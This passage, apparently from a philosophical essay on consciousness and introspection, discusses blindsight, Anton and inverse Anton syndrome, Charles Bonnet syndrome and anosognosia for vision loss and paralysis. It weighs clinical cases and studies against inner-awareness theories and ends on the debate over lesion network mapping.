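If blindsight is unconscious vision, the patient has a first-order state but no experience, and the chain breaks between link 2 and link 3. The judgement "I don't see it" and the report of it would both be correct, so GY would be a reliable witness about his own mind, though his visual system is unusual. The first-order state could then do a surprising amount by itself.

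If Phillips is right, the damaged first-order state still produces an experience, and the break comes later. It might be at link 5, the introspective judgement, because the patient classes a faint and featureless experience as no experience. Or it might be at link 6, the report, because the patient knows there was something but says no out of habit or frustration, or because the question seemed to be about something else. GR's answers on the two scales fit either possibility. P4's first answers belong at link 6, since he had noticed his sensations and had only misunderstood where they came from.

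I find a mixed reading the most plausible for GY, in which he sometimes experiences something happening and reports it if asked in the right way. He may often have no experience of dim static stimuli, and he probably has none of features such as colour. The chain would then break at link 3 for some stimuli and features and at link 5 or 6 for others, within one patient and sometimes within a single trial.

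On any of these readings, the data do not show whether GY is aware of an experience that he has but denies. That awareness is link 4, and no experiment described here measures it separately from the judgement and the report.

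## Anton syndrome: blind patients who say they see

Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but say they can see, whereas blindsight patients report less sight than their answers suggest they have. Patients with Anton syndrome often describe what they claim to see in front of them, and when they get it wrong they blame dim lights, the wrong glasses or a lapse of attention. In the first century, Seneca described a woman called Harpaste who had suddenly gone blind without knowing it, and who kept asking her attendant to move her because, she said, her rooms were too dark.

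Anton syndrome is named after Gabriel Anton, an Austrian neurologist and psychiatrist who published a paper in 1899 on how people with cortical blindness and cortical deafness perceive their own condition. Cortical blindness results from damage to the visual cortex or the pathways leading to it, and the eyes may be healthy. Anton's patients were demonstrably blind or deaf but did not notice it. According to EyeWiki's *Anton Syndrome*, one was a deaf 69-year-old with damage to both temporal lobes. Doctors now use the name only for blindness, but the deaf patient suggests that people can also fail to notice the loss of another sense.

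Doctors can establish the blindness without relying on what the patient says. The patient does not blink at a threatening hand, and the eyes do not follow a finger or a light. The pupils still respond to light, because that reflex does not pass through the visual cortex. Recordings of the brain's electrical response to visual stimuli can confirm that the blindness is complete.

Everyday behaviour also reveals patients' blindness. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but denied any loss of sight. She gave quick, wrong answers to questions about her doctor's tie. Left alone with a tray of food, she felt for the cutlery and fed herself. She accepted help to avoid spilling, but still would not agree that she was blind.

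### Causes, onset and recovery

Stroke is the most common cause. The typical strokes affect the posterior cerebral arteries, which supply the occipital lobes. According to *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*, they usually damage both the primary visual cortex and the neighbouring association areas, which process its output further. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* notes that the two sides can be damaged at different times, with a new stroke completing the damage that an older one began on the other side.

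Damage to the occipital lobes may not be enough to make patients deny their blindness. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* suggests that the denial more often comes from injury to the white matter of the parietal lobes, which would cut the connections between intact regions. In a few patients, the blindness comes from damage between the eye and the cortex, as when a frontal tumour presses on the optic tract. *When visual metacognition fails*, by Michel, Gao and colleagues, points out that these patients tend to have prefrontal damage too. Prefrontal damage can impair thinking in general, so it is hard to tell what makes them deny their blindness.

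*Insights into Anton Syndrome* (Atallah, Badary and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published cases in patients aged 6 to 96, with a median age of 55. Symptoms usually begin suddenly. Patients then become aware of their blindness slowly, over days, weeks or occasionally years, and there are no clear cases of patients denying it again once they have accepted it. In several cases, patients realised that they had been blind just as some of their vision came back, which is the opposite of what one would expect and a clue to how people notice deficits.

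Recovery of sight depends on the cause. Patients are unlikely to recover fully after strokes in both occipital lobes. One woman whose Anton syndrome followed an attack of multiple sclerosis regained her acuity over about two years, and the first sign of improvement was that she understood something was wrong with her eyesight.

### The conversations with H.S.

The most closely studied patient, a woman known as H.S., was left completely blind by strokes in both posterior cerebral arteries but denied that she was blind. Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak examined her and reported the case in *Imagery without perception* (1995). Macpherson reproduces parts of her conversations with one of the doctors.

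When the doctor asked what she could see of him, H.S. mentioned his head and a white coat. He was wearing one, but most people would expect a doctor to wear one. He then covered his face with a black fan, and she said she could see his eyes. She thought he wore no glasses. When he asked whether she *saw* if he wore any, she again told him what she thought and added that she might be mistaken. She did not think he had a beard. She said she saw his face, that it was rather tanned, and that his haircut was normal.

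Next, he opened and shut a pair of scissors. She asked whether they were scissors, and said that she saw them only vaguely and had "guessed a little". He then silently hid them under the table and asked what she could see of them. She gave a description that fits almost any pair of scissors, with the handles at the top and the cutting part below, and confirmed that she was seeing this.

On another occasion she said she saw an exercise book when the object was a comb. She thought something was written on the cover but did not know what. When the doctor asked more, she said the letters were small, with no capitals, and agreed when he suggested that the script was Latin. He asked whether the image might come from her memory and whether there might be no exercise book at all. She insisted that she did see one.

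H.S. was right about the scissors, which she could hear, but wrong about the comb, which makes no noise unless used. Goldenberg and his colleagues could often trace what she claimed to see to a sound or to something she had touched. They proposed that these sensations produced visual images in her mind, which she may have confused with real perception.

### Two readings of her reports

Macpherson distinguishes between two judgements that patients like H.S. appear to make, that they see things and that they are having visual experiences, which they may describe as blurry, vague or weak. The first judgement is false, since the patients are blind, but whether the second is true is disputed.

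On Goldenberg's imagery reading, H.S. has visual experiences, but they are mental images, or perhaps hallucinations, that she mistakes for sight. This fits the inner-awareness theories easily, because she could be aware of an image and still misjudge what sort of state it is, like the dental patient who mistakes pressure for pain.

On the no-experience reading, which Macpherson prefers, H.S. has no visual experience and confabulates. When asked about something she cannot see, she bases her answer on what she knows, hears and expects, but sincerely believes she is reporting what she sees.

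The no-experience reading is more troubling for first-person authority. Giustina and Kriegel explain introspective errors as misclassifications of experiences the person is aware of, but here there would be no visual experience to misclassify. They could reply that H.S. misclassifies something else, such as the sound of the scissors or a thought about them. This is possible, but people do not ordinarily mistake sounds or thoughts for seeing. Higher-order thought theorists would have to consider whether H.S. has a thought about a visual state that does not exist. Macpherson holds that H.S. does not strictly judge that she has a visual experience, but is in a state she cannot tell apart from such a judgement.

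### Sounds and leading questions

Both readings can explain why H.S.'s reports followed what she heard. If the sound of scissors calls up an image of scissors, she describes the image. If it only makes her believe there are scissors, she describes what she believes scissors look like.

Sounds commonly evoke visual images. Nanay (2018), in *Multimodal mental imagery*, gives the example of hearing a noisy coffee machine in the next room, which would normally be both visible and audible. Michel and his colleagues quote an older author who supposed that a blind patient who hears someone light a match, or feels its warmth, believes he sees it.

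Macpherson thinks the details of the reports are evidence that Anton patients do not have visual experiences. H.S. claimed to see the doctor's eyes but could not say for certain whether the doctor was wearing glasses. Her descriptions also changed with the questions. If her experiences had changed with them, a doctor's hair would have appeared or disappeared when somebody mentioned it, and letters would have taken on a typeface when she was questioned about them. Macpherson argues that a normal person would find this disturbing and say so, whereas Anton patients do not.

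This argument is strongest if the supposed experiences are like ordinary seeing. Mental images often behave in the way Macpherson finds bizarre. A reader who learns halfway through a novel that the heroine has red hair can change their picture of her without alarm. One can also picture a friend's face without picturing whether the friend is wearing glasses. H.S. recognised that her sensations were not like normal vision, although she would not accept that they were only images. Her answers are roughly what one would expect from someone describing a faint mental image to a doctor who keeps asking for more detail.

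The imagery reading still has to explain why H.S. took something so faint and changeable for sight. Michel and his colleagues suggest a failure of reality monitoring, the capacity to tell signals the brain generates itself from signals that come through the senses. Macpherson's reading also needs a second fault, since a person with no visual experience might be expected to notice that she has none. Macpherson considers her account the simpler of the two, but allows that explaining the syndrome may take three or even four factors. The imagery reading does add an experience to the explanation, but most people have mental images anyway, and the addition is a small one if there is independent evidence that H.S. had them.

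### Charles Bonnet syndrome

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight and have vivid, complex hallucinations, but are otherwise normal. They may see people, animals, plants or whole scenes, in colour or black and white, sometimes more clearly than they ever saw real things. Teunisse and colleagues, quoted by Macpherson, found in 1996 that 49 patients (82 per cent of their sample) had always known immediately that the hallucinations were unreal.

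Macpherson uses this finding against the two-factor theory of delusions. According to that theory, a strange experience first leads someone to form a belief, and a fault in reasoning then stops them from giving it up. In the Capgras delusion, for example, a man's wife may suddenly feel unfamiliar to him, so he concludes that an impostor has replaced her, and no evidence changes his mind. Applied to Anton syndrome, the theory would be that patients have visual experiences, conclude that they can see, and keep believing it when doctors tell them otherwise. But Charles Bonnet patients have visual experiences, and most of them do not conclude that they can see.

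The quality of the experiences does not easily explain the difference either. Charles Bonnet hallucinations are often vivid, while Anton patients tend to describe what they see as vague or blurred. If vividness produced belief, the Charles Bonnet patients should be the ones who believe they are really seeing. Patients in both groups also lack conscious control over what appears to them.

The comparison shows that a visual experience is not enough to make a blind person believe they can see. But it leaves open whether Anton patients have such experiences, because the two groups differ in more than their beliefs. Most Anton patients have extensive brain damage, which may have impaired their ability to recognise that an image is self-generated. People who hallucinate in schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease often believe their hallucinations are real, so a hallucination that one person dismisses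 may well convince another. Nearly a fifth of Teunisse's sample did not always realise at once that they were hallucinating.

A fault in recognising images would also explain why the usual signs of unreality did not help H.S. When the doctor suggested that the exercise book might be a memory, he was asking her to tell remembering from seeing, which on this account she could no longer do.

### Patients who deny blindness but describe nothing

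Some patients with Anton syndrome do not describe any objects. One man told his doctor that he could not even attempt to say how many fingers the doctor was holding up. When the doctor said he had thought the man could see well, the man raised his voice and answered that he could.

If he had been mistaking mental images for sight, he would presumably have seen some number of fingers, or at least a hand. His answer suggests that he had nothing to report but still held a general belief about his eyesight. Michel and his colleagues conclude that imagery may explain some cases of Anton syndrome but not all, and this patient supports their conclusion. A patient's belief that he can see could persist without any images to support it.

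Patients' accounts of recovery raise a further difficulty for the imagery reading. If their images had deceived them, they would be expected to say afterwards that the images had stopped, or that they had realised what the images were. Patients have not specifically reported either. This is only weak evidence, because some people with Anton syndrome also have memory problems and may remember little of the blind period.

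Some blind patients' claims to see are partly true. Some cortically blind people keep small islands of vision, or can see moving things but not still ones. *The “Altitudinal Anton’s Syndrome”* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a 69-year-old who had lost the upper half of the visual field to a stroke and insisted that nothing was wrong. The patient made no deliberate response to things shown in the upper half, but responded faster to a stimulus in the lower half, where vision remained, if an identical one had first appeared in the upper half. The patient therefore had unconscious or unreported processing in the blind area, as in blindsight, and also denied having a blind area. The study does not show that this processing caused the denial, since the patient could also have based it on normal sight elsewhere. But it does mean that a doctor should look for residual vision before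 concluding that a patient's claim to see has no visual basis.

### What preserved imagery can show

H.S. could answer questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects. Goldenberg and his colleagues took this as evidence that she could still form visual images. This seems to support their view that she mistook such images for sight, since someone who could not form them could hardly make that mistake.

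It was surprising that she could do so, because the scan in *Imagery without perception* showed that the strokes had destroyed almost all of her primary visual cortex, leaving only small remnants at the back of the left occipital lobe. Goldenberg's group concluded that imagery can survive severe damage to this area but that some islands of visual cortex might still be necessary. In *Cortical blindness and visual imagery* (1995), Chatterjee and Southwood went further, concluding from three cortically blind patients that the primary visual cortex is not essential for images recalled from memory.

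Answering such questions correctly does not prove that a patient has images, however. *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (2010) describes a patient, MX, who abruptly lost the ability to picture things. He reported almost no imagery on standard questionnaires but performed normally on standard tests of imagery and visual memory. Either he had images that he did not report, or he answered by some other means. If he used other means, H.S. could have too, and might have known that a letter has a curved part without picturing it.

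MX's case raises the same problem about imagery that GY's raises about sight. MX's performance shows that the information is available to him, but his reports suggest that he does not experience it. The problem is harder with H.S. Those who doubt that MX has images can cite his own reports, but the reliability of H.S.'s reports is in dispute.

### Evidence that could decide between the readings

Brain imaging might help by comparing a patient's claims to see an object with her claims only to know what it is. Suppose she hears or touches a series of objects, and says that she sees some of them but can only tell what the others are. If her visual association areas became active just before she claimed to see an object, and the pattern of activity matched the shape she described, that would considerably strengthen the case for the imagery reading. If those areas were destroyed, or were no more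 active when she claimed to see than when she did not, the no-experience reading would be more likely.

Examining the primary visual cortex alone would not show whether a patient with Anton syndrome can still form mental images. Many studies have found activity there while people imagine things, and magnetic stimulation of the area can disrupt imagery. But *The architect who lost the ability to imagine* notes that some people with an intact primary visual cortex have severely impaired imagery, while others without a working one seem to have intact imagery. The damage in Anton syndrome usually extends to the association areas, so a researcher would have to determine how much of those areas survives in each patient.

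Even if a scan showed activity in the right areas, it might not settle whether the patient has visual experience. The dispute about blindsight is over whether visual processing can occur without experience, and someone who thinks blindsight patients have no visual experience could say that this patient's images are unconscious too. On that view, a first-order representation of scissors in her brain would lead her to say that she sees scissors, without any visual experience. The scan would still rule out the simplest version of Macpherson's account, in which the patient draws only on her beliefs.

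The imagery reading seems slightly better for H.S. She distinguished her sensations from normal vision, she often tied them to something she had just heard or felt, and there is some independent reason to think she could still form images. The no-experience reading is more natural for the man who shouted that he could see well. Doctors diagnose Anton syndrome by blindness and denial, not by what the patient experiences, so the name may cover both kinds of patient.

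### Inverse Anton syndrome

In inverse Anton syndrome, patients who have usable vision insist that they are blind. Very few cases have been published. *Denial of visual perception* (Hartmann and colleagues, 1991) describes a patient who claimed to be totally blind after a stroke. But in the upper right part of his visual field, he could name objects, colours and famous faces, recognise emotions in faces and read single words, with more than half of his answers correct. When the researchers confronted him with this, he still denied seeing anything, and said things like "I feel it" and "it clicks". *Denial of visual competence* (Suchy and Osmon, 1995) is a two-page report of what may be another case.

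This man could do far more than GY. Someone guessing which of two intervals contained a light will be right half the time by chance, but will almost never guess the name of a face or a printed word. He could also say what he had picked up without a list of answers to choose from.

Hartmann's group thought that damage to the parietal lobe, which helps to direct attention, had disconnected its attention systems from visual perception. The patient could then use visual information to name objects without noticing that he was perceiving them. Loss of language could produce a similar denial if a patient no longer understood the question or could not find words for what he saw, so a clinician would need to rule this out before accepting the denial. Language loss explains Hartmann's patient poorly, because he could name things and answered questions about how he knew, though he might at most have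 had a narrower problem with the word "see".

Ned Block took an interest in such patients because he distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Block asked whether a state could be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious, and imagined a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt his own guesses. It simply comes to him that there is an X in his blind field, as the answer to a problem might, but he has no experience of seeing it. Hartmann's patient, to whom the name of an object just "clicks", seems to be a real example.

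Kauffmann replies in *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further* (2004) that neither superblindsight nor inverse Anton syndrome is a case of access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. He would not count "weak dispositional states" as access-conscious, so information would not qualify merely because the person would use it under the right conditions. He also suggests that access consciousness might better consist in being reflectively conscious of a phenomenally conscious state.

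If access consciousness requires experience by definition, no patient could have access without experience. Kauffmann's proposal may better capture what we ordinarily mean by being conscious of something, but it leaves open whether Hartmann's patient had visual experiences when he named the faces. The patient's visual information also seems to have been more than weakly available, since he could use it to name what was in front of him.

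If the patient had visual experiences without being aware of them, that would refute the universal claim of inner-awareness theories. If he had none, as Block's comparison suggests, his denial was true and the case does not count against the theories. Nor does it count against them if he had faint or unusual experiences and was peripherally aware of them, but could not attend to them well enough to judge that he was seeing. Hartmann's parietal explanation fits this last possibility quite well, because peripheral inner awareness does not require attention, while an introspective judgement ordinarily does. But it would fit equally well if the damage had removed the inner awareness and left the experience, and the patient's answers would have been the same.

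## Anosognosia: how a deficit is noticed or missed

Although H.S. insisted that she could see and Hartmann's patient insisted that he could not, most people who misjudge a deficit simply fail to notice that they have lost part of their vision or the use of an arm. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the term anosognosia in 1914 for two patients who were paralysed on the left side and seemed not to know it. Neurologists have since extended the term to many other impairments, and Anton syndrome counts as anosognosia for blindness.

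Whether an unnoticed loss counts against inner-awareness theories depends partly on the difference between an absent experience and an experience of absence. Someone in a dark room with their eyes open has a visual experience of darkness, but nobody has a visual experience of the space behind their head, not even of darkness or emptiness, and people rarely think about this. If a stroke makes half of the visual field like that space, the patient has lost a great deal of experience without experiencing a gap.

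Awareness of a deficit also differs from awareness of an experience. Being aware of a deficit means knowing that one can no longer do something, which requires a comparison with the past or with other people. Inner awareness needs no such comparison, and the universal claim requires inner awareness only where an experience occurs. So a patient who has not noticed the loss of half their visual field could be aware of every experience they still have.

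Michel and colleagues attack the looser idea that a drastic change in one's experience must be obvious, and unnoticed deficits do count against it. Inner-awareness theorists need not hold this idea, since a person can be aware of one experience on Monday and another on Tuesday without being aware of the difference between them.

One man who had lost all colour vision told his doctors that the coloured objects in front of him were all greyish. When they pointed out that he had lost his colour vision, he was astonished and blamed poor lighting. They asked whether colourless food had been hard to eat, and he said it had not, because you simply know what colour your food is. His introspective judgement (link 5 in the chain from stimulus to explanation) was probably right, since things did look grey to him, but his explanation of why they looked grey (link 7) was wrong.

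### How often people miss a loss of vision

Hemianopia is blindness in half of the visual field, usually after a stroke. Michel and colleagues list studies in which 19, 41, 55, 62, 85 and 88 per cent of patients were unaware of it. Some of the variation probably comes from when researchers tested the patients. The study that found 19 per cent tested people within a week of the stroke, while the one that found 62 per cent tested them within 24 hours and excluded people with psychiatric disorders, including dementia.

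The 62 per cent comes from Celesia, Brigell and Vaphiades, who thought most of these patients had failed to discover the deficit. The review *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* compares their result with a much larger study by Rowe and colleagues, in which 16 per cent of 479 patients with field loss did not complain of it, and 10.6 per cent had no visual complaint of any kind. *A Prospective Profile of Visual Field Loss following Stroke*, which seems to describe the same cohort, concludes that most patients were aware of their loss. Patients will report more once they have had time to bump into things or a doctor has told them about the loss. Over half of patients may well be unaware of it on the first day, but that figure would be a poor guide to the following months.

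Unlike some Anton patients, hemianopia patients rarely invent objects in the missing half of their visual field. They often accept that they have a deficit once a clinician demonstrates it with perimetry, although a few remain unaware for months afterwards.

Eye diseases may go unnoticed even more often. Age-related macular degeneration damages the centre of the retina and can leave a blind area in the middle of a person's view. In a study of 153 people with the disease, 56 per cent did not know they had blind areas affecting both eyes together, some as large as a hand at arm's length. Two other studies found 84 and 98 per cent. About half of people with open-angle glaucoma, in which pressure in the eye damages the optic nerve, do not know they have it. This is weaker evidence, because there may be little to notice in the early stages.

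### From expectation to updated belief

Michel and colleagues propose that a person notices a visual deficit in four steps.

1. Expectation: the brain forms an expectation of what normal vision would deliver.
2. Comparison: it compares this expectation with the signals that actually arrive from the eyes.
3. Error signal: if the two differ enough, the comparison produces a signal that something is wrong.
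4. Updated belief: the metacognitive system, which monitors the person's own mental states and performance, combines the error signal with what the person already believes about their eyesight. The person concludes that they have a deficit.

If no error signal arrives, people go on believing that their vision is fine. The researchers sum this up as "no news is good news". Similarly, a driver can't tell from an unlit oil warning light whether the engine is healthy or the bulb has blown.

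The process can fail in three main ways.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|
| Filling-in with failed reality monitoring | The brain replaces missing input with images it has generated, and the person takes them for sight, so no mismatch appears | Anton patients who describe objects in detail |
| No suitable expectation | The brain has nothing normal to compare the input with, either because of damage or because the expectation has slowly changed | Hemianopia, colour loss, glaucoma, macular degeneration |
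| Impaired metacognition | The system that should update the person's beliefs does not do so | Some patients with prefrontal damage |

Everyone has a mild version of the first failure. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, and the visual system fills it in so well that most people never notice it. Some hemianopia patients report a little filling-in across the midline of their vision, but there is no evidence that filling-in can cover an entire visual field. Filling-in is therefore a better explanation for patients like H.S. than for most people with hemianopia.

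The second failure has two forms. In a slow disease, the person's expectation may adapt to their worsening eyesight. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman's peripheral vision starts at 100 and drops by 1 point a month, and each month her expectation moves halfway towards her current vision. The gap between the two grows to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and never reaches 2. If she notices only gaps of 5 or more, she can lose half her peripheral vision in just over four years without noticing. Glaucoma often takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and some patients say that their sight has improved.

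On this reasoning, a stroke that removed 50 points overnight ought to be obvious, but many stroke patients do not notice such a loss. Michel and colleagues suggest that the damage in these patients affects the expectation as well as the vision. A man who wonders whether his sight has changed may try to remember or imagine how things used to look. If imagining the left half of a scene depends on the same areas as seeing it, his imagined scene will lack a left half too, and he will find no mismatch when he compares it with what he sees.

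This explanation works only if the lost areas are necessary for imagery, and the cases of H.S. and other cortically blind patients cast doubt on that. Michel and colleagues could argue that such patients fall under the first failure instead. To test the explanation, researchers would need to compare imagery for the blind part of the visual field in patients who noticed their loss and patients who did not.

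The third failure lies in the metacognitive system. Around 75 per cent of people with frontotemporal dementia, which shrinks the frontal and temporal lobes, are unaware of their illness, and those with more frontal shrinkage tend to be less aware. Hemianopia patients who are unaware of their blindness are also more overconfident when answering riddles than those who are aware of it. They may have been overconfident before the stroke, or the stroke may have impaired their judgement more widely.

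### Partial and total loss

The framework implies that a person should notice a partial loss more easily than a total one, because the surviving parts of the visual system can still produce an expectation for the damaged parts to violate. This would explain why several patients with Anton syndrome, hemianopia and colour loss realised that something was wrong only when their vision began to return. The man who blamed the lighting, for example, became aware of his colour loss as his colour vision recovered over two months.

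These recoveries are suggestive, but other explanations fit them. The brain as a whole recovers after a stroke, so a patient's vision and judgement may improve together without one causing the other. Returning vision also lets a patient notice that the left side is clearer today than yesterday, even without remembering what it was like before the stroke.

Patients also miss some partial losses. Some people with partial colour loss have described objects as "washed out" without recognising that their colour vision had changed. The man Carota and colleagues studied had lost only the upper half of his field and still denied any visual problem. Macular degeneration leaves most of the field intact, yet more than half of the 153 patients missed it. So the amount of surviving field cannot be the main factor. The prediction is more plausible if "partial" means that enough machinery survives to form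 an expectation about the missing part, but researchers cannot easily measure this independently of whether the patient notices.

### Discovery by inference and the cognitive awareness model

Levine argued in 1990 that people must infer a visual loss from evidence, such as repeatedly knocking into door frames on one side, because the loss is not immediately obvious to them. This account fits hemianopia well, since many patients find out only when they fail a test they expected to pass. It also explains why patients with widespread brain damage might take longer, as they may forget the evidence or reason badly about it.

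Michel and colleagues accept that people have to infer their deficits, and add an account of where the evidence comes from. Levine's view alone does not explain why a clear demonstration of the deficit fails to persuade some patients for months. But if these patients' metacognitive system does not update beliefs properly, more evidence may make little difference.

A rival account, the cognitive awareness model, began as an explanation of why people with Alzheimer's disease do not realise how poor their memory has become. Each person has a "personal database" of how well they usually perform. A comparator checks their latest performance against it. When the comparator detects a failure, it updates the database and alerts a metacognitive awareness system.

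The model therefore allows three kinds of anosognosia. Suppose a woman with Alzheimer's disease forgets an appointment. In primary anosognosia, the comparator detects the failure but the awareness system does not make her conscious of it. In executive anosognosia, the comparator does not detect the failure. In mnemonic anosognosia, she may recognise that she forgot, but the database does not change, so the next day she again believes her memory is good.

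To cover deficits like blindness and paralysis, Morris and Mograbi added local comparators for particular abilities, including vision. If only the visual comparator fails, a patient might miss their blindness but know about their other problems. Michel and colleagues think this is right but incomplete, because the visual comparator can fail to signal for very different reasons, such as slow adaptation in glaucoma and self-generated images in Anton syndrome. They also argue that memory cannot be the whole explanation, because many people with hemianopia or eye disease have no memory problem, and people with Anton syndrome usually learn of their blindness over time. The two accounts are so similar that few existing findings favour one over the other.

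### Paralysis and the motor comparator

Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body. According to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, patients unaware of their paralysis may say they can grasp an object with the paralysed hand, walk, or climb stairs. When they try to move and fail, they often claim they have moved.

Researchers commonly measure anosognosia for paralysis with Bisiach's four-point interview scale. A patient scores 0 for mentioning the paralysis unprompted, 1 for mentioning it only when asked about the limb's strength, 2 for admitting it only after the examiner demonstrates it, and 3 for not admitting it even then. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) cites rates after right-hemisphere damage of 32 per cent in the very first days, 18 per cent within the first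 week and 5 per cent at six months. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, gives 10 to 18 per cent for all acute stroke patients with weakness on one side.

Several researchers explain these cases with a standard model of how the brain controls movement. When a person decides to lift an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles and predicts what the movement will feel and look like. A comparator checks this prediction against the signals that come back. If the arm stays still, the two don't match, and the person notices the failure. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou review experiments on the proposal that this monitoring breaks down after some strokes in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. If a patient can still intend and predict a movement, but the comparator does not register that the expected signals are missing, it would seem to the patient that the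 arm had moved.

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested the effect of intention by showing patients a lifelike rubber hand in place of their own paralysed one. Sometimes the patients meant to move the hand, and sometimes they expected the experimenter to move it. Patients with anosognosia were more likely to claim that a motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it. The hand was equally still in both conditions, so poor eyesight or inattention to that side cannot easily explain the difference.

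If the intention gives these patients an experience of moving, they may be correctly reporting that experience when they say "I felt it move," even though they are mistaken about the arm. A patient could also believe that the arm moved without having any experience of movement. The rubber-hand result fits both possibilities, and the dispute closely resembles the one about whether H.S. had images. Other theorists hold that patients feel phantom movements, or that they lack the sensory feedback needed to notice that the limb is weak.

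Pacella and colleagues do not think faulty monitoring of movement is enough to explain anosognosia. It can explain why a patient believes she has just raised her arm. It explains much less clearly why she still expects to climb the stairs after several weeks of needing help to get out of bed, or why she does not change her mind when her doctors tell her she is paralysed.

### Patients who seem to know more than they say

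*Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* distinguishes explicit awareness, which patients can express, from implicit awareness, which shows only in what they do. Some patients say they are not paralysed but act as though they know they are. Hemianopia patients who are unaware of their blindness may turn their heads more often towards the blind side. The woman with Anton syndrome who felt for her cutlery while denying she was blind might be another example of implicit awareness.

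Behaviour of this kind does not prove that the patient has a hidden belief about the deficit. A person can learn to turn their head because it helps them find things, much as people adjust their step on an uneven floor without thinking about it. Michel and colleagues also point out that such habits can make the deficit harder or easier to notice. Turning the head brings more of the scene into view, which reduces the mismatch that might have revealed the blindness. But a patient who notices that they keep turning their head may wonder why.

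The way a question is phrased can also change how patients rate their abilities. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, assessed 64 stroke patients with paralysis on one side, and control subjects. They tested movement and sensation and immediately asked the patients how well they had done. They also gave a standard interview about awareness, and asked patients to estimate their performance before and after attempting tasks. Some patients who overrated their own abilities gave lower ratings when asked how well another person in their condition would manage.

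This finding suggests that those patients had the information they needed to judge their paralysis but did not apply it to themselves. It also fits the comparator account. To judge whether she can tie a shoelace, a patient may imagine doing it, and the imagined movement succeeds because her ability to plan is intact. She need not imagine moving her own hands to judge whether someone else could do it.

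Researchers usually ask about awareness in the first person. *Mentalizing the body* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2016) tested whether patients can think about their bodies from someone else's point of view, and Pacella and colleagues cite it as evidence that patients with anosognosia find this difficult. That need not conflict with the evidence above, because answering a question about another person's abilities is a different task from seeing oneself as another person would, and patients could be better at one than the other.

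Video may give patients that outside view without their having to imagine it. In 2009, Fotopoulou and three colleagues reported that a patient with severe anosognosia regained lasting awareness of their paralysis after watching a recording of themselves. The patient saw the motionless arm from outside while not trying to move it, so no new intention to move could mislead them. Researchers later tried the method with two more patients, one of whom watched recordings in several sessions. Many patients regain awareness within weeks of a stroke anyway, so a few cases without a comparison group cannot establish how much the recordings helped.

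### Lesions and networks

Pacella and colleagues looked for the brain damage that makes patients unaware of their paralysis. They compared 95 patients who were unaware (scoring 2 or 3 on Bisiach's scale) with 79 who were fully aware (scoring 0), all of whom had right-hemisphere strokes. They used each patient's scan, usually a CT scan, to estimate which of the brain's long connecting tracts the damage had interrupted. The comparison controlled for age, education, lesion size, time since the stroke, severity of paralysis, neglect and memory span.

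Unaware patients were more likely to have damage to the insula, temporal pole and striatum, and interruptions in three systems of connections. One helps to plan and monitor movement, another links areas involved in memory and emotion, and the third directs attention to important events. A model that included all of this damage predicted unawareness better than one with only the control variables or one with only the grey matter damage. The researchers conclude that no single kind of damage fully explains the condition.

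This is the largest of these studies, but it only estimated tract damage from the site of the lesion. It also studied patients about five or six weeks after their strokes on average, by which time many patients who are unaware at first have regained awareness. Other researchers have found that the crucial damage changes with time. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* summarises a prospective study in which damage to the insula and nearby areas mattered most in the first days. Patients who remained unaware later had further damage, including in the premotor cortex, hippocampus and amygdala.

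A second line of research looks for a brain network common to unawareness of blindness and unawareness of paralysis. In *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023) analysed 267 lesions that had caused blindness or weakness, some with awareness and some without. They used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at each lesion site. The networks differed for vision and movement, but lesions linked to either kind of anosognosia were connected to the hippocampus and the precuneus, areas associated with memory. Kletenik said in a statement published by Medical Xpress (2023) that people need memory to compare their current vision with stored information.

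Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, also compared the two conditions using data from healthy brains, but they found the shared disconnection in frontal and parietal regions that control movement and attention. Both groups think each condition combines damage specific to vision or movement with something common to both. They disagree about whether the common part relates more to memory or attention.

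Kletenik's method, lesion network mapping, has since drawn severe criticism. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, reduce it to one line of algebra. If C is a table of connection strengths between all regions in healthy brains, and M is a table marking which regions each patient has damaged, then the network map is the sum of the rows of M × C. The method therefore adds up the rows of C that correspond to damaged regions. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, these rows cover most of the table, and the map reflects how well connected each region is in healthy people, whatever the patients' symptoms.

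The critics re-analysed 102 published maps and found them very similar. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74 per cent of them. Of the 78 maps with available lesion data, 70 did not differ significantly from maps the critics made with random artificial lesions.

Kletenik's team compared lesions that left patients aware with lesions that left them unaware, which should help because subtracting one group's map from the other removes any background pattern they share. But the critics argue that comparisons like this still draw on the same table and so tend to reproduce its main patterns. Voyles Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that two defenders of the method, Shan Siddiqi and Kletenik's co-author Michael Fox, re-analysed their own data and found that the maps were specific to particular conditions.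 František Váša, a neuroscientist who spoke to her, takes a position between the two sides.

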